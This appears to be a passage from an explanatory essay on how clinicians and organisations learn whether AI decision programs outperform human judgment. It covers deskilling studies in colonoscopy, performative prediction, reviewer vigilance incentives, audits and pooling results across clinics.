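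Few programs stay the same through years of use. Qi and Wang (2026) point out in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* that new models often arrive within months, and that people's learning may not keep pace. Programs that read medical images tend to change more slowly, because a major change can require a new approval. But if a radiologist sees 300 masses a year and her program is right either 85% or 75% of the time, she needs about a year to be 95% sure which. If the vendor replaces the program every six months, she will usually not become that sure about any version.

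She can apply some of the evidence about the old version to the new one, since the two are probably similar. She has to guess how much, because an update can also break a program, much as a change of image format broke the kidney program in its silent trial.

### The cost of never settling

De Véricourt and Gurkan showed that when prevalence is low, a radiologist who follows whichever she currently trusts more, her own judgment or the machine's, never settles on the better machine, however long she uses it. In the earlier example, this leads to 34 extra errors per 1,000 cases.

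Her distrust of the machine leads to more errors when the condition is rarer. If prevalence and her action threshold were both 5%, following the better machine would give her two false alarms for every cancer, and her trust would fall quickly. She would follow her own judgement 69% of the time instead of 34%, and would make about 69 extra errors per 1,000 cases, including three or four missed cancers.

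There is no direct evidence that experts in real workplaces keep overruling good machines for this reason, and a simpler habit could produce the same pattern. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people averaged their own forecast with the algorithm's, always giving each about the same weight. As a result, they followed the algorithm too closely when they had information it lacked, and not closely enough when they had none. Telling them which facts the algorithm used reduced the problem.

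Professional pride may also contribute. Yu and Talwalkar interviewed 16 practitioners and researchers in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025). They found that decision makers often put their own experience ahead of a machine's advice, although people in all four fields said that views of AI had improved with exposure.

Some partial overruling is worth keeping. The same special issue includes a field experiment at an American chain of car-parts shops, where letting people adjust the forecasts that fed an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. In another experiment, loan evaluators working with an algorithm did better than the evaluators or the algorithm alone, and they gained most when they overruled it because of contradictions in its reasoning.

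### Losing the human yardstick

Working with a machine may change how good human experts are, and therefore whether the machine beats them. Suppose a radiologist was right 80% of the time before the program arrived, and years later is right only 75% of the time without it. A program that is right 78% of the time now beats her, though it is worse than she used to be. Switching it off now would do harm, but another hospital whose radiologists have never used it and are still right 80% of the time would be wrong to buy it.

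Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a loss of this kind among 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four centres introduced a program that marks suspected growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the program was on.

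In the three months before the program was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined with the program off, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

With the program on, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of 734 patients. A trial that began after the program arrived would therefore have shown a gain of three percentage points, even though the same doctors had found adenomas in a larger share of patients before they used it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some published trials may have exaggerated the benefit of such programs by comparing them with doctors whose skills the programs had already weakened.

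The study doesn't establish that the doctors lost skill. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the mix of patients changed. Detection was lower than before even with the AI on. Busier doctors or healthier patients could explain that about as well as lost skill. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference to the drop, but nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and these are the adenomas that matter most for preventing cancer.

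van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a milder reading. A doctor who can rely on a program to spot growths may practise spotting less and put more effort into other things, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They argue that this is unsafe only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills that doctors need when the program is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials.

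The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a longer study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Detection without the program did not decline, and it improved among doctors who had started with high detection rates. The team included people who had developed the program, so the result needs repeating elsewhere. If the result holds, a program's advantage over doctors can also disappear because they learn from using it.

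### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A biopsy shows whether a mass is cancer no matter what the program predicted. But many other predictions are about events that the supervisor can still prevent, and when the supervisor does prevent one, a correct warning can look like a false alarm.

Suppose a program warns nurses which patients on a ward are about to deteriorate, and is as accurate as the better machine in the earlier example. Of 1,000 patients, 200 would deteriorate without early treatment. The program flags 180 of them and 80 others. The nurses treat everyone it flags, and treatment prevents deterioration in three quarters of the 180 who needed it, so only 45 of the 260 flagged patients deteriorate. Only 17% of the program's warnings then seem right, although 69% were. This makes it look worse than the worse machine, which would be right in 27% of its warnings if no one were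 treated.

For a supervisor who took these outcomes at face value, the drift would be −0.016 instead of +0.23. She would slowly become certain that the program was worse, even though she saw what happened to every patient and applied Bayes' rule correctly. The more effective the treatment, the worse the program looks. A program can also look better than it is. If doctors withdraw life support because it predicts that a patient won't recover, the patient's death seems to confirm the prediction.

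Juan Perdomo and colleagues named the general problem performative prediction in 2020. Each model changes the population it makes predictions about, and its developers then retrain it on data from the changed population. Perdomo's team showed that if the population reacts weakly enough, retraining settles on a stable model, which is the best fit to the data it produces itself but isn't necessarily a good model. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ ÷ γ, so retraining converges if that number is below 1. Here ε measures how strongly people react, and β and γ describe how the penalty for errors changes with the data and the model, respectively.

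Valdrighi and colleagues added selective labels to this theory and found that the guarantee can fail completely. In their example, every loan applicant would repay, and nine in ten are of one type. The model can favour the rarer type by any amount from zero up to a maximum. If the bank saw every applicant's outcome, retraining would reduce this preference to zero. But if the model starts with even a slight preference, the bank lends only to the rarer type. Those borrowers all repay, so retraining on their loans pushes the preference to its maximum. This happens even though applicants don't react to the model.

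Valdrighi and colleagues keep the refused applicants in the calculation and assume the worst that is plausible about them, given how similar applicants repaid. In a simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, a lender using this method did nearly as well as one that saw every outcome. A lender that retrained only on accepted applicants did not, and reusing data from earlier rounds hardly helped it. The method requires a limit on how much repayment can differ between similar applicants, which the lender can't learn from accepted loans. In one test, the researchers estimated the limit from a small group whom the lender accepted at random, so the method still needed some exploration.

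The same thing could happen in a clinic whose vendor retrains the program on biopsied masses. If the radiologist mostly biopsies what the program flags, each new version is trained mainly on masses the old version chose, and on few of the cancers the old version missed.

### Staying alert when errors are rare

A supervisor has less reason to check a machine carefully as it improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called this the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that when output is almost always correct, reviewing it almost never changes anything. The pay needed to keep a reviewer vigilant therefore rises sharply as the machine gets more reliable.

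A simple calculation shows how sharply. Suppose checking a case takes effort worth $1, a careful reviewer catches every error, and the employer sees only whether the final decision was right. The employer pays a bonus B for each correct decision, and the machine errs in a share e of cases. A reviewer who checks everything earns B − 1 per case, and one who approves everything unread earns (1 − e) × B. Checking is worth her while only if

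B ≥ 1 ÷ e

The bonus must be $10 per case if the machine errs in one case in ten, and $1,000 if it errs in one in a thousand. If selective verification brings only one error in ten to light, the bonus must be ten times as large.

Doctors' attention also seems to slip, even though they have motives other than money. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when a program was marking growths. They also cite one in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected a program's help.

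Better incentives can reduce the problem, at least briefly. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a new payment scheme significantly reduced overreliance on AI advice among 180 participants. But paying for accuracy alone may not have that effect. In an experiment by Ben Greiner and colleagues, described in the special issue, people estimated Airbnb prices, and performance pay increased both their effort and their reliance on the algorithm. Neither experiment resembles spending years reviewing a machine that is rarely wrong.

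A supervisor stops learning if she stops looking and no longer forms her own judgement. In the model, her belief is certain to move towards the truth only while she follows that judgement.

### When a stronger machine lowers performance

Qi and Wang's model shows how misjudging a machine can waste its improvements. A worker has C hours. Each project takes t₀ hours to set up, then the machine attempts it, and then she spends t hours checking and correcting the result. If a is the machine's strength, the expected number of successful projects is

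(1 − e^(−a − t)) × C ÷ (t + t₀)

More checking makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker chooses t to maximize the number of successes, based on how strong she believes the machine is. The table applies the formula to a 40-hour week with one hour of set-up per project.

| Machine's success rate by itself | What the worker believes it is | Hours of checking per project | Projects | Successes |
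|---|---|---|---|---|
| no machine | – | 1.15 | 18.6 | 12.7 |
| 10% | 26% | 0.69 | 23.7 | 12.9 |
| 21% | 50% | none | 40 | 8.3 |
| 21% | 21% | 0.80 | 22.2 | 14.3 |

In the second and third rows, the worker overestimates the machine's strength by the same factor of three. With the stronger machine, she stops checking altogether, so she succeeds less often than with the weaker machine or with none. Qi and Wang prove that this can happen whenever the overestimate is large enough. If she underestimates the machine, a stronger one never lowers her output, but she gains less from it than she could. An employer that pays for each use of the machine may benefit from mild underestimation, because the worker then checks each project more carefully.

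In the model, she can take on as many projects as she likes. A radiologist usually can't, but a hospital could create the same problem by giving her more scans once a program saves her time.

Experience may not correct the mistake. Qi and Wang cite a trial by the evaluator METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. Those tools are from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones, but the trial shows that people can misjudge even their own speed.

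### Recording her own answer first

Before she sees the program's answer, the radiologist can write down whether she would order a biopsy. This requires no experiment on live cases. It mainly helps her avoid misreading her evidence, because the method de Véricourt and Gurkan describe for learning from unconfirmed cases needs both her answer and the program's. Her recorded answers also let the hospital track her accuracy on confirmed cases and detect a loss of skill.

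Chanda and colleagues could count how many answers the AI corrected and how many it made wrong only because their physicians first answered on their own. Nobody seems to have tested whether answering first helps supervisors judge a machine correctly over several years. It doesn't reveal any missing outcomes, and physicians may be careless if their first answers have no consequences. A hospital could encourage radiologists to take care by scoring their first answers against the biopsies.

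### Independent audits

Auditors can uncover some of the missing diagnoses without changing any decision, either by tracing patients who weren't biopsied through a cancer registry or by giving a random sample of cleared scans to a panel of specialists. They need about 600 cases with a known diagnosis, on average, to tell a program that is right 82% of the time from one that is right 78%, while the radiologist would have to see 1,900 masses.

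Audits are also the best way to deal with a program that is replaced often. Once a hospital has a set of cases with known outcomes, it can run every new version on them before switching over. It has to keep the set secret from the vendor, who could otherwise train the program on it. It also has to add new cases as scanners and patients change.

van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring doctors' performance with and without the program separately, and scheduling periods of work or simulation with it switched off. Switching it off for live patients changes the advice but leaves the decision to the doctor. The Polish centres did this by date, and the ethics approval waived patients' consent. If the program is known to help, simulation with old cases is fairer to patients.

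Auditors can keep supervisors alert by mixing old cases that the program got wrong into their daily work, as airports do with images of fake weapons. If one case in twenty is a planted error, the bonus in the earlier calculation falls from $1,000 to about $20.

There is little evidence on what years of regular audits achieve, but some evidence that feedback makes people more willing to use an algorithm. In an experiment by Dargnies and colleagues with 754 managers, described in the special issue, telling managers how well they had done at hiring raised the share who handed the task to an algorithm from 34% to 50%.

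### A date for the decision

A hospital can avoid endless hesitation by deciding in advance when it will adopt or reject the program. De Véricourt and Gurkan suggest that their results could guide such decisions. The value of a deadline depends on the evidence the hospital collects before then, because a deadline doesn't remove any obstacle to learning.

The radiologist would get sound evidence by following her own judgement until the deadline. But if she sees the program's answers and comes to trust it more than herself, continuing to follow her own judgement would be exploration, and her patients would get what she believes is worse care. A silent trial avoids this conflict because she never sees the program's answers.

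Suppose the hospital runs the program silently until the radiologist has ordered 40 biopsies, which takes about 125 masses, and adopts it if it was right about at least 32 of them. The hospital would reject the better machine less than 2% of the time and adopt the worse one less than 1% of the time. If the machine is the better one, waiting leads to about 12 more errors than adopting it at once. Hesitating leads to 34 more errors per 1,000 cases, so the trial is worthwhile if the hospital will use the program for more than about 360 masses in all. If the vendor replaces the program sooner, the hospital loses much of the benefit.

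After adoption, the radiologist will again see the program's false alarms and few of its successes, and she may want to reopen the question. The hospital should do so after a failed audit or a new version, not because of false alarms alone. She must still be free to overrule the program, as the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, so adoption can only make following it the default. That freedom need not do much harm. In a study described in the special issue, Bianchi and Brière found that letting investors make the final decision when using an automated adviser cost them very little.

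### Pooling results

Radiologists can learn faster without an experiment by pooling their results. If 20 of them each read 5,000 screening mammograms a year, together they would collect the 107,000 cases needed for the small gap in about 13 months, instead of the 21 years one radiologist would need. They would have to keep results from different versions of the program separate and check that it works equally well on every clinic's scanners.

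But more cases don't correct a biased selection. If all 20 radiologists in the earlier example followed the better machine and counted only their biopsies, their combined belief would move towards the wrong answer 20 times as fast as one radiologist's would.

Pooling can reveal hidden outcomes only if the clinics make different decisions. A clinic with a lower threshold for biopsy tests masses that a clinic with a higher threshold leaves alone. If the two see similar patients, the clinic with the higher threshold can use the other's results to estimate what it is missing. In the same way, researchers can use a lenient judge's files to estimate how the people a strict judge detains might have behaved. A program that every clinic follows would remove most of these differences, so clinics should start pooling their results before they have all adopted it.
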